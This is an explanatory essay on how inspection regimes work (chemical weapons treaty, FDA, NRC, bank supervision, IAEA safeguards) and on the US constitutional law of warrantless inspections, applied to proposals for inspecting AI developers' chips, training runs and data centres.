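# Access, secrecy and enforcement in inspection regimes, and how they could apply to AI compute and training runs

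## What an inspection regime consists of

An inspection regime is a set of legal duties and official powers that lets an outside body enter an organisation and check whether it follows the rules. Governments run such regimes for nuclear power stations, drug factories, banks and food plants, and arms control treaties let states inspect one another. These regimes exist because people inside an organisation know far more about it than outsiders do. A plant manager who cuts corners can often hide it from customers and neighbours for years, but an inspector with the right to enter and read the records has a better chance of noticing.

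### The five parts

Every inspection regime has five parts. A duty sets out what the organisation must or must not do. In a declaration, the organisation formally states what it holds and does. Access lets inspectors check that statement against the site, the records and what staff say. The inspectors then reach a finding, and a bad finding brings a consequence, ranging from a letter to closure.

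The *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the treaty that has banned chemical weapons since 1997, follows this order almost article by article. Article I sets out the duty never to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any that exist. Article III requires each state to declare, within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it, whether it has such weapons, where they are and in what quantities, along with any production facility it has had since 1 January 1946. A long Verification Annex governs access, including points of entry and approved equipment. Article IX covers fact-finding, and Article XII covers measures to correct violations, including sanctions.

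The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the Chemical Weapons Convention for its 193 member states. It reports that it has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, but this covers only the stockpiles that states admitted to having.

### A regime with its parts missing

In 2012 an outbreak of fungal meningitis in the United States killed more than 60 people and made hundreds ill, according to *Drug Compounding* (2013), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The source was a contaminated injectable drug from the New England Compounding Center (NECC), a pharmacy in Massachusetts. Compounding means mixing or altering a drug to suit one patient, such as turning a pill into a liquid for a baby. States regulate compounding as ordinary pharmacy work, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA)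 regulates drug manufacturers. NECC had a pharmacy's licence but was making drugs in large batches for national sale.

All five parts of the federal regime for compounders were weak. The duty was unclear because a 1997 law exempted compounders from some drug rules on certain conditions, and two federal appeals courts disagreed about how much of that law survived a free-speech challenge. What the FDA could demand therefore varied by region. Declarations were limited because manufacturers had to register with the agency but most ordinary pharmacies did not. GAO found that some compounders may have registered anyway so that they could advertise as "FDA-registered", which buyers could easily mistake for approval. Some compounders challenged the FDA's authority to inspect them, and officials had to obtain 11 warrants from 2002 to 2012 to get access. The agency could not rely on its own findings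 either, because its database did not identify every inspection of a compounding pharmacy or how each one ended.

GAO was describing compounders in general, but the FDA did gain access to NECC. The Washington Examiner's *Lawmakers say FDA fell short in policing pharmacy* recounts that the agency inspected the firm in 2002 and sent a warning letter in 2006, and that complaints kept arriving until 2012. The FDA never imposed a consequence that stopped the firm. A Senate HELP Committee staff report, *The Case for Clarifying FDA Authority* (2013), counts at least 52 reports of harmful or dangerous NECC products over those ten years. It also describes Ameridose, a sister company where FDA inspectors found serious problems in 2008. The agency drafted a warning letter, which its lawyers tentatively cleared in March 2009 but then held for months over a single sentence. By September the agency considered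 the letter stale, because more than a year had passed since the inspections, and never sent it.

Lawmakers disagreed about the cause. House Republicans argued that the FDA should have closed NECC on the complaints it already had. The Senate staff put more weight on the unclear law, though they also blamed the agency for lacking inspection criteria and a way to track cases. Both could be right, since officials who are unsure of their authority tend to hesitate. Congress passed the Drug Quality and Security Act in 2013, and GAO later found that the act had helped clarify the FDA's powers.

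### Licence, inspection, audit, evaluation and supervision

People use these five words loosely, and the differences matter most when a firm would like to refuse.

A licence is conditional permission to do something otherwise forbidden, and the authority that grants it can take it away. The clearest case is nuclear power, where a US company needs authorisation from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to operate a plant. Congress created the NRC in 1974 to keep civilian uses of radioactive material safe. The NRC's *How We Regulate* describes three separate jobs: authorising the plant (licensing), verifying that the licensee runs it properly (inspection), and issuing sanctions if it does not (enforcement). Licensing makes inspection and enforcement easier because a company that wants to keep operating has a strong reason to let inspectors in.

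An inspection is an examination by someone with legal authority to conduct it. FDA's *Inspection Basics* defines it as "a careful, critical, official onsite examination of a facility" to determine whether it complies with federal law. The word "official" excludes a visit by a consultant. The FDA inspects to monitor products already on the market, to follow up complaints or suspected quality problems, and to check some applications for new products. It also warns that any inspection is only a snapshot in time. Conditions at a facility may change within days.

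An audit here means an examination that the firm has agreed to. US public companies, for example, hire accounting firms under contract to audit their accounts. After a run of accounting scandals, Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation under the Securities and Exchange Commission, to register the accounting firms, set auditing standards, inspect the firms' work and discipline them.

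An evaluation tests an AI model itself, for instance with a fixed set of questions or by trying to provoke it into misbehaving. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company by agreement, with access close to an employee's. The European Commission, by contrast, has legal powers over AI models. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) groups evaluations, inspections and monitoring under "audit". That suits the paper's question of whether public or private bodies should do the work, but it is less helpful to someone drafting a law because it doesn't show whether the firm can refuse.

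Their comparison of nine regimes is still useful. In aviation, public bodies design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. Public involvement was greater where the information was sensitive and the possible harm to outsiders was large. They conclude from this that governments should take part directly in AI evaluations that need access to a model's internals. They did not measure which regimes worked better, so their account of what governments do is only weak evidence of what governments should do.

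Supervision is continuous oversight of one firm by officials who have wide rights to information and discretion over what to ask for and what to do. It comes from banking. In the US, the Federal Reserve, the central bank, shares federal supervision with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a Treasury bureau that charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* distinguishes supervision from regulation, which sets the rules. Supervisors also look for badly managed risks that no rule foresaw, so examiners can tell a bank to make changes even if it complies with every rule.

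In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes applying this approach to AI. The law would forbid developers to train a model above some threshold of computing power unless they submitted to supervision. This amounts to a licence with supervision as its main condition. Officials could then read internal documents, interview staff and delay a release if they saw serious risks. Wills concedes that supervisors may grow too deferential to firms that could pay them far more, that discretion can turn arbitrary, and that an agency holding many company secrets is a target for hackers. Wills judges none of these problems fatal, based on experience in other industries, but those industries have not always had such a large pay gap between supervisors and firms.

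### Inspectors of states

Unlike the American agencies, the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, check governments. A domestic regulator checks whether a reactor is safe, whereas the IAEA checks whether the state is misusing its nuclear facilities or diverting material from peaceful uses. IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes a yearly cycle in which the agency compares what it learns about a state with the state's declarations, then draws a formal conclusion. States accept these checks by signing agreements.

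Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, and that the OPCW has about 100 inspectors. They also examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties nearly always inspected each other. Treaties among many states used an institution's inspectors 47 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for treaties between two. Two governments can inspect each other, but mutual inspection becomes unmanageable among a hundred or more. An accusation from a rival is also easier to dismiss than one from a neutral body.

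### Three kinds of secret

Inspection involves secrets on both sides, and they need different protection.

A firm's secrets are its designs, customers and methods, and the danger is that an inspector sees or takes away more of them than the job requires. OPCW policy is to verify the destruction of chemical weapons while protecting legitimate national security and proprietary interests, and the treaty has an annex on confidentiality. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the lead US agency for these inspections at most private American plants, tells companies to identify their confidential business information beforehand. The company has to do this because an inspector cannot know in advance which equipment or records would be useful to a competitor.

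Inspectors keep the time and place of the next visit secret. According to the American Chemical Society, the OPCW picks each site from a confidential long-term schedule, and the team studies the site's earlier declarations and drafts a plan before the OPCW notifies the state. Secrecy protects the inspection only until that notice goes out, after which the site has whatever time the rules allow to tidy up.

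Inspectors and the organization they inspect both know the findings, and someone has to decide whether the public should know them too. US banking law forbids both the examiner and the bank to disclose examination findings. By contrast, the law requires the PCAOB to publish a report on each inspection of a public company's auditor. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), an article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, calls that duty unique among US regulators with inspection powers. It also suggests that the PCAOB may be under pressure to go easy on the largest firms. If so, publication is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because lenient inspections produce unreliable reports.

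### Compute, training runs and data centres

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called model weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A training run is a long computation that produces the weights by adjusting them repeatedly, using a large body of data, to improve the outputs. Compute is the computing capacity this takes, and engineers measure it in operations (single steps of arithmetic) or in chips.

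The chips sit in a data centre, a building that supplies large numbers of computers with power, cooling and network connections. The operator runs the data centre, and tenants rent machines there. An AI developer may be both. If the operator and tenant are separate companies, each may lack information the other has. The operator knows how many chips the building holds, who rents them and how much electricity they draw, while the tenant knows what they are computing. An inspector who questioned only the operator could learn that one customer kept thousands of chips busy for three months and still not know whether that was a training run. Bank supervisors have met a similar problem, and their authority extends to companies that perform certain activities for banks under contract, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Supervision by Federal Regulators*.

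AI is harder to inspect than uranium or pills. A model's weights are a file, so they can be copied without anything going missing for an inspector to notice. A terabyte of weights crosses a 400-gigabit-per-second link, the sort found inside modern data centres, in about 20 seconds. Under a 1987 missile treaty, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate, but a model can leave over a network. The work also leaves little physical trace. A large data centre's electricity use is hard to hide, but it does not show whether the chips are training a medical model or a cyberweapon. Purpose also matters under the chemical treaty, which permits toxic chemicals for industry or medicine so long as the types and quantities fit those uses, so the contrast Andersson Sundén and colleagues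 draw with sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, is a little too neat. It is hard to see what the matching quantity would be for a training run. Nearly all AI expertise sits in a few private firms, where a senior engineer at a leading developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, while IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000. Those inspectors' knowledge also stays useful for longer, since chemical inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities turn over every 6 to 24 months.

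## Obtaining the legal right to enter

An inspector's legal right to enter can come from a statute, a licence condition, a warrant from a judge, or a treaty in which a state agrees to inspection. These sources differ in whom they bind and in how much the inspector may see once inside. A right to walk through a building does not always include a right to read files, question staff, take samples or log in to computers.

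A statute binds everyone it covers, but it gives inspectors only the powers it lists. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets US Labor Department inspectors enter nearly any workplace at reasonable times, examine the equipment and materials there, and question employees in private. The Act's list does not include records. The department added them by regulation, but in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) the US Supreme Court rejected its view that inspectors could examine such a broad range of documents without a warrant. A law for AI developers would have to name training logs and source code, because an inspector learns very little about a training run by looking at the machines.

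A licence condition binds only the company that holds the licence, but it can give inspectors broader access than a general statute because the company applied for the licence on those terms. A warrant covers the place and things the judge describes in it. A treaty binds the state, which must then use its own law to open privately owned sites. For example, under the 1998 US act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, the government seeks a warrant when a plant's owner withholds consent.

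### When American inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches and lets judges issue warrants only on "probable cause". In a criminal case, that means good grounds to expect evidence in a particular place. It was less clear how this applied to a routine safety check, in which the inspector suspects nobody. In 1959 the Supreme Court held that a city health inspector needed no warrant, but it overturned that ruling in 1967.

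In November 1963, San Francisco housing inspectors went three times without a warrant to the ground-floor rooms where a tenant named Camara was living, apparently in violation of the building's occupancy permit. Camara refused to let them in, and the city brought a criminal charge for the refusal. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with Camara in 1967. It reasoned that, without a warrant, an occupant could not tell whether the law called for an inspection of that building, how far the inspector could go, or whether the inspector was authorized at all, and could find out only by refusing entry and risking a conviction.

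The Court loosened what probable cause means for inspections. A judge may issue a warrant if the agency has reasonable standards for choosing an area, such as the age and condition of its buildings, and those standards cover the address. This answered the city's argument that a warrant rule would end routine inspections, since nobody has evidence against a particular building before looking at it.

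*See v. City of Seattle* (1967), decided the same day, extended the rule to business premises. A warehouse owner had refused entry to a fire inspector on a routine citywide canvass. The Court compared the inspection to an administrative subpoena, a written demand for records that an agency can issue itself. Such a subpoena must be limited, relevant and specific, and the company can ask a court to review it before facing any penalty for refusing. The Court saw no reason to give a company less protection against a physical inspection than against a subpoena.

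Justice Clark, dissenting in both cases, called the new warrant a rubber stamp, but cited figures suggesting that it would matter more than the majority expected. In Portland, Oregon, where home inspection was voluntary, occupants refused 2,540 of 16,171 visits in 1966, about one in six. In San Francisco, where refusal was a crime, inspectors met fewer than ten refusals in a year. These were homes, so the figures are weak evidence of how a company with lawyers would behave, but they suggest that people let inspectors in partly because they believe they must.

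### The closely regulated exception

Three years later the Court began to make an exception. In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), federal agents had searched a caterer's premises for liquor without a warrant. The Court held the search unlawful because Congress had made refusing entry an offence but had not authorised agents to enter by force. But it accepted that Congress could authorise warrantless searches in a trade with a long history of close government supervision. In *United States v. Biswell* (1972) it upheld a warrantless search of a pawnshop whose owner held a federal licence to sell sporting guns. The Court reasoned that a dealer who accepts such a licence knows the business will be subject to inspection.

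The Labor Department tried to extend this exception to the whole economy. On 11 September 1975 one of its inspectors asked to see the working areas of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Bill Barlow, who ran the firm, asked whether anyone had complained. No one had; the agency's selection process had picked the firm. Barlow refused entry because the inspector had no warrant. The Court held in *Barlow's* that the exception covered a few unusual trades and could not extend to every business engaged in interstate commerce. The workplace act let inspectors decide whom to search and when, and a warrant would have required them to justify the choice. Inspections could still be unannounced, because a judge can issue a warrant *ex parte*, after hearing only the inspector.

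Mine inspectors fared better in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), where the Court upheld an inspection without a warrant. An inspector had returned to a Wisconsin quarry to check on 25 earlier violations, and after about an hour the company's president refused to let the inspection continue without a warrant. The Court reasoned that the mine safety act already gave owners much of the protection a warrant would. The act set how often inspections took place and what standards operators had to meet. It also barred forced entry, so an inspector who was refused had to go to a federal court, where the owner could ask for protection of trade secrets. The company objected that quarries had come under federal inspection only in 1966 and had no tradition of supervision. The Court answered that if a long history of regulation were required, inspectors could never enter a new and dangerous industry, such as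 nuclear power, without a warrant.

Justice Stewart thought this removed the reason for the exception. A gun dealer consents to inspection by entering a trade known to be supervised, but many quarry operators were in business before inspections began. Stewart wrote that, on the majority's reasoning, Congress could call any industry dangerous, regulate it heavily and then search it at will. That fairly describes what the decision permits, which is why supporters of AI inspection would rely on the decision.

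The test that courts now use comes from *New York v. Burger* (1987). Five plainclothes police officers had entered a Brooklyn junkyard, asked for the owner's licence and the book of vehicles and parts that state law required, and found that the owner had neither. They checked serial numbers and found stolen cars. The Court first asked whether the trade was closely regulated, and decided that it was. Dismantlers needed a licence, had to keep records open to the police, faced criminal penalties, and belonged to a junk trade that New York had regulated for at least 140 years. In such a trade a search without a warrant is reasonable if it meets three conditions:

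- The government has a substantial interest behind the regulation.
- Searches without a warrant are necessary to make the regulation work.
- The statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant: it tells the owner that inspections will come and what they cover, and it limits the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

Justice Brennan objected that almost any business could now count as closely regulated, since New York City also licensed bowling alleys, sidewalk cafes and locksmiths. He added that treating the power to inspect as evidence of close regulation would be "obvious bootstrapping". New York's highest court later rejected the exception under the state constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992).

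*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) narrowed the exception. A city ordinance made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and a hotelier who refused faced up to six months in jail. The Court struck the ordinance down, five votes to four, because it gave hotels no "precompliance review", a chance to have a neutral decision-maker look at the demand before the hotel faces a penalty for refusing. The Court thought this review would be a light burden on police, since an officer can fill in a subpoena form on the spot, most businesses will comply, and an officer who reasonably fears tampering can guard the register until a hearing.

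Los Angeles also argued that hotels were a closely regulated industry. The Court disagreed, noting that in 45 years it had recognised only four such industries: liquor, guns, mining and car junkyards. Running a hotel is not dangerous in itself, even if criminals can use one, and rules that apply to most businesses do not make an industry closely regulated. Even if hotels had qualified, the ordinance would have failed *Burger*, because searches without review were not necessary and nothing limited which hotels the police searched or how often. Justice Scalia, in dissent, thought it odd to require this much process when the police only looked at a register and never went beyond the front desk. Little, in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, reads the decision as narrowing the older cases, though it overruled none of them.

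Lower courts have since struggled to decide which industries count as closely regulated. In 2024 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent a case about a licensed Kansas animal business back to the trial court to decide whether the trade qualified. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, the factors the appeals court identified include a history of warrantless inspection, the extent of the rules, and whether other states have similar ones. In its brief in *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that another trial court read the exception too broadly.

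The dispute closest to AI is over Maine's requirement that lobstermen carry GPS trackers that report their position around the clock. The Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* (2026), a brief urging the Supreme Court to take the case, raises the question of whether attaching the device is a trespass and so an unreasonable search. Liberty Justice Center's *Thompson v. Wilson*, filed in the same case, argues that even a closely regulated business should get review before it must comply. A regulator that wanted permanent monitoring equipment on AI chips would face both arguments.

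### What real powers cover

Section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives the FDA its right to inspect. According to *See*, the Court found that the original version did not oblige companies to accept inspections without a warrant, and Congress amended it in 1953. An inspector who shows credentials and hands over a written notice may now enter, at reasonable times, any factory or warehouse that makes or holds food, drugs, medical devices or cosmetics for interstate trade. The inspector may examine the equipment, materials, containers and labelling.

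At a plant that makes prescription drugs, section 704 extends the FDA's inspection power to "all things therein" that bear on whether the drugs break the law, including files, processes and controls. It excludes financial data, prices, sales data other than shipment data, most personnel data, and research data apart from specified kinds, such as data on new drugs that the company must already report. Pharmacies that follow local pharmacy law and dispense on prescription are exempt from this wider records power, which let large compounders dispute what the FDA could read. An AI law copied from section 704 would be nearly useless if it kept the research exclusion, since a developer could describe most of its training work as research.

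The NRC's rule, 10 CFR 50.70, is much broader. Reactor licensees must open their premises, records, activities and nuclear materials to inspection so far as these relate to the licence. They must also give the commission's inspectors a rent-free office. Resident inspectors get "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have identified themselves and met the plant's security and safety rules. Staff may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. In *Barlow's*, the Labor Department argued that an employer who lets workers into a room cannot object to an inspector entering it, but the Court replied that an inspector is not an employee. The nuclear rule avoids that objection by requiring the licensee to give inspectors the same access as employees.

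Bank examiners have the most broadly worded right of access. Under 12 USC 481, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary, and may question its officers and agents under oath. Section 1820 gives federal agencies similar powers over banks with federal deposit insurance. Under section 484, no one may exercise "visitorial powers", an old term for the right to inspect a corporation, over a national bank except as federal law, the courts or Congress allow. State examiners have only a narrow exception, to check compliance with unclaimed-property laws. Designers of an AI regime would also have to choose between one inspector with full access and several with overlapping claims.

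None of these three texts mentions model weights, and only the banking statutes expressly allow questioning under oath. The texts usually treat computers as a form of record. Since 2012 the FDA has also been able to demand a drug maker's records in electronic form, before an inspection or instead of one.

The IAEA's powers come from agreements with states, which mostly follow a model published in 1972 as INFCIRC/153. The model covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, but on routine inspections, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points", where they may measure and sample the material, and see the records the agreement requires. If the agency thinks the state's information is inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection, but it needs the state's agreement to go to additional places. Inspectors could therefore visit the declared buildings on a site regularly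 without any right to look in the building next door, and Iraq took advantage of this before 1991.

The Additional Protocol, whose model text is INFCIRC/540 (1997), fills much of that gap for states that accept it. Inspectors may go to any place on a nuclear site and take environmental samples, such as dust wiped from a wall, which can reveal material that is no longer there. They may also ask to sample elsewhere, though a state that cannot allow this may offer a nearby location or another way to meet the request. Neither model text lets the agency compel scientists to answer questions, and a state can reject an individual inspector. An international inspectorate for AI would start with the same limits unless states agreed to broader powers.

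### How far a licence can require consent

The gun dealer's case shows why a regulator might want to license a trade. *Barlow's* repeats the reasoning that a business in a licensed trade takes the benefits and in effect consents to the burdens. *See* did not question the many schemes that require an inspection before a business opens or a product goes on sale.

Consent given through a licence has limits. A licence that every business needs is not enough, and Los Angeles failed when it relied on the licences that hotels must hold. A condition requiring access must also serve the purpose of the licence. Access to an AI developer's chip inventory and training logs is easy to connect with the safety of its models, but access to its legal advice or its staff's medical records would be much harder to defend. Courts judge the reasonableness of such conditions case by case. Companies already in business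 have a stronger objection than newcomers because, like the quarry operators in Justice Stewart's dissent in *Dewey*, they did not choose to enter a supervised trade. After that decision, the objection is not enough by itself. A licence also binds only the licensee, so a separate company that runs the developer's rented data centre would have to be licensed itself or placed under a statutory duty.

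*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* defends supervision of the leading AI companies by arguing that no other form of regulation would work. Supervision involves wide discretion, which worried the Court in the workplace and hotel cases. Banks are subject to similar discretion under their government charters, but their industry accepted that arrangement long ago. A new AI supervisor would do better to start with defined powers and ask Congress for more later.

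### Trade secrets as property

Companies that accept an inspection can still object to losing a trade secret. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides. The law let the agency use those data when judging rivals' applications and publish some of the data. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use.

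Whether the government had taken Monsanto's property depended on the law in force when the company submitted its data. From October 1972 to September 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for material that companies marked as a trade secret, so disclosing that material could be a taking. Before that period there was no such guarantee. After it, the law set out in advance how the agency could use and disclose the data, and a company that submitted data anyway accepted those terms in return for the right to sell its product. Where there was a taking, Monsanto could claim compensation but could not normally stop the disclosure.

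An AI statute should settle the terms before inspectors see any trade secrets. An agency that promises secrecy and later publishes may owe a great deal of money, because publication permanently ends a trade secret, while confidential inspection leaves most of its value intact.

It is less certain that Congress could set any terms it liked. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Court read *Monsanto* as a decision about hazardous products and declined to treat permission to sell a harmless product as a special benefit. AI developers will say that their position is closer to that of the raisin growers. According to Lawfare, xAI has already argued that AB 2013, a California law requiring developers to publish general information about their training data, takes its trade secrets without compensation. A rule that let officials inspect trade secrets without publishing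 them would be easier to defend.

### An unannounced visit to an AI developer

Suppose Congress passes a law that lets federal inspectors enter any company that develops AI, at reasonable times, and examine anything relevant to the safety of its models. The law makes refusal a crime but does not require developers to hold a licence. An inspector arrives without notice at a developer's office and asks for the records of every large job run on its chips in the past year. The company's lawyer asks whether the inspector has a warrant and, because there is none, refuses.

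Under *Burger*, the government first has to show that AI development is closely regulated. It would probably fail, because AI developers need no licence and face no detailed federal rules, and the search would then need a warrant. If a court did find AI development closely regulated, the government could easily show a substantial interest in preventing serious harm from AI, but it would have more trouble showing that searches without a warrant are necessary. Engineers can alter a log file in seconds, so the case for surprise inspections is stronger than it was for hotel registers. But the Court answered that argument by pointing to *ex parte* warrants, which an AI agency could also get. The statute is also a poor substitute for a warrant, because it sets no schedule, gives no criteria for choosing companies and covers "anything bearing on safety".

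*Patel* is worse for the government. The lawyer could go to jail for refusing the demand and had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review it, so a court would very likely hold the law invalid on its face, meaning for every company.

An inspector with no statute would have even less to rely on, and that is roughly the US federal position in 2026. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to models before release. The firm questions how voluntary the framework is, because it is backed by the threat of export controls. Such pressure may produce access, but it gives an inspector no right to enter when a company refuses. The EU, by contrast, has put its powers of access to models into legislation.

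### Could AI become a closely regulated industry?

The argument for treating frontier AI as a closely regulated industry begins with *Dewey*, where the Court said that an industry can qualify even if its regulation is recent, and gave nuclear power as an example. AI rules are also accumulating. Akerman, a law firm, described Illinois as close to enacting SB 315, which would make large frontier developers disclose their safety procedures for catastrophic risks and undergo a yearly outside audit. The companies affected are few and well advised, and could hardly claim surprise if Congress created a detailed inspection scheme. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses. A statute drawn this way would strengthen the argument, because each company would know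 whether the law applied to it.

For now, the case against applying the exception to AI is stronger. The Court in *Patel* treated its list of four industries as deliberately short. AI has no tradition of government inspection, and a law requiring private audits does not create one. It is also debatable whether the work is inherently dangerous. Developers will say that a general-purpose model is like a hotel, which criminals can use but which is not hazardous to run. Supporters of the exception will answer that a model able to help build a weapon is dangerous on the developer's own premises, whoever the customers are. The supporters' argument seems stronger for the most capable models but weak for a company that trains a model to sort invoices, so an exception for "the AI industry" would cover far too much.

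Inspecting an AI company could also expose more private information. The four recognised trades deal in physical stock, such as bottles and car parts, while an AI company's systems may hold millions of customers' private conversations. The Court raised a similar concern on a smaller scale when it noted that modern hotel registers contain driving licence and credit card numbers.

A federal licence with detailed safety rules would considerably improve the odds that the exception applies, and a few years of regular inspections would improve them further. Until then, an agency that relied on the exception would risk its first contested inspection becoming the test case.

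### A statute that would stand

Congress could authorise inspections by requiring a licence to train models above a stated amount of compute. The licence would oblige the developer to admit inspectors to named places and give them named records, such as chip inventories, job logs and safety test results. The law would set out in advance who may see trade secrets and whether any may become public. Data centre operators that rent machines to licensed developers would have a matching duty.

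The agency would publish neutral criteria for choosing whom to visit. For ordinary records it would send an administrative subpoena, which the company could ask an administrative law judge to cancel or narrow. The company would have to preserve the records in the meantime, so no one would need to guard them as a police officer would guard the hotel register. For a surprise visit the agency would first get an *ex parte* warrant from a judge. It would have to show only that the company met the published criteria, and would not need evidence of wrongdoing. Penalties for refusal would start only after a judge had heard the company's objection or issued the warrant.

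When the inspector arrives with a warrant, the company's lawyer can see which records it covers and why the inspection plan selected the company, so there is much less to argue about. The agency gives up very little surprise, because the company learns of the warrant only when the inspector presents it. If an employee reports a hidden training run, the agency can use the report as specific evidence for a warrant, since workers remain free under *Barlow's* to report what they see.

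The warrant would need careful drafting. In *Barlow's*, the government said in its application that the visit was part of an inspection programme but never described the programme or explained why it included that firm. The resulting order covered "all other things therein", and the Court warned that a search needs especially careful limits when it involves documents. An AI inspector may not know what a company calls its logs or which system holds them, so the warrant should describe records by their content, for example records of every job that used more than a stated number of chips. It should also cover records that the company can retrieve from elsewhere, since the office the inspector enters may contain no training data.

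## Deciding what must be declared, how often to inspect and how much notice to give

Inspectors who may enter a plant still need a declaration to check it against, and regulators must decide how often to inspect and whether to give notice. Nuclear safeguards use the most exact kind of declaration, in which states count their nuclear material and the IAEA checks the count.

### Counting plutonium

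States divide their nuclear plants into zones in which operators can measure everything that enters or leaves. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the main document, called a physical inventory listing. It gives the type, quantity, location and form (pellets or powder, for example) of all the nuclear material in a zone. The IAEA compares these listings with what its inspectors measure and calculates whether anything is missing:

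material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should end the year with 600 kg. If the staff can find only 570 kg, 30 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, it may be stuck inside pipes, or the staff may have measured the receipts slightly wrong.

A 1 per cent measurement error on 8,000 kg of plutonium is 80 kg. That is ten times the amount the IAEA is trying to detect, a "significant quantity" of 8 kg, which is roughly enough to make a bomb. A gap of 30 kg could therefore be measurement error and doesn't prove that any plutonium is missing.

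If we treat the 80 kg as a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely errors spread, the IAEA would have to ignore any gap below about 130 kg to keep false alarms down to one year in twenty. A theft of 8 kg would then raise the chance of an alarm from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent. A thief would have to take about 260 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs, before the chance of an alarm reached 95 per cent.

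Balancing the accounts every month makes losses easier to detect. The plant handles about 670 kg a month, so a 1 per cent error is less than 7 kg, and the accounts would reliably show a loss of about 22 kg. But a scale that reads slightly low in January will probably read low in February too, and a thief who took a little each month would leave the same pattern in the accounts. Japan's Tokai plant, which separated plutonium from used reactor fuel, had a long-running gap of this kind. In 2003 officials acknowledged that the accounts had come up 206 kg short over about 25 years. They later recalculated the gap as 59 kg.

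The IAEA therefore adds seals, cameras and visits. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it since the last inspection, and a camera above a storage pond records whatever a crane lifts out. Neither depends on weighing plutonium accurately. Inspectors still have to visit to check the seals, watch the recordings and take their own samples.

Krawec's version for AI is a "hardware inventory report", in which a developer or data centre operator would confidentially report its chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment to a central authority. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no such authority exists. Chips are easier to count than plutonium, which can stick to pipes and does not come in whole units. But a correct list of chips does not show what they computed, so a separate account of compute is also needed.

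### Sites that nobody declared

Material accounts cover only the material a state has declared. Iraq had a safeguards agreement in the 1980s, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha without finding a serious problem. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, close to the buildings inspectors had been visiting.

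Until then the IAEA had mostly checked whether a state's declarations were correct. After Iraq it also had to check whether they were complete, which is much harder because inspectors cannot visit every building in a country. The Additional Protocol of 1997 therefore gave inspectors more access and required states to declare more. States that accept it must describe every building on a nuclear site, research on making nuclear fuel even where it uses no nuclear material, uranium mines, the manufacture and export of specialised equipment, and their nuclear plans for the next ten years.

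Most of these activities are legal and harmless. The IAEA wants to know about them because a secret programme needs people, equipment and ore that also appear elsewhere in a country's economy. If a factory makes more centrifuge parts than the declared plants could use, inspectors have a reason to ask where the rest went.

Inspectors also compare what a state tells them with what others publish. Krawec describes an IAEA database that automatically collects news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts about nuclear activity, and updates twice a day. Analysts, each responsible for particular countries, then confirm or discard the entries. Krawec recommends a public version for AI, covering research papers, patents and shipments of computing hardware, and considers it the most feasible of the three tools the paper discusses in detail because it needs nobody's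 consent. Such a database could probably reveal a very large new data centre, which needs land, power lines and thousands of chips. It would do much less to reveal a developer that rented ordinary amounts of compute from several operators at once.

### How often to visit

The IAEA bases the frequency of its checks on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into a weapon. It aims to detect a loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, because these could be made into a weapon quickly. It allows three months for plutonium still in used fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. Some states also volunteer trade data more often than the Additional Protocol requires. A formal report is due once a year, but Krawec notes that a state can choose to send extra reports monthly or quarterly.

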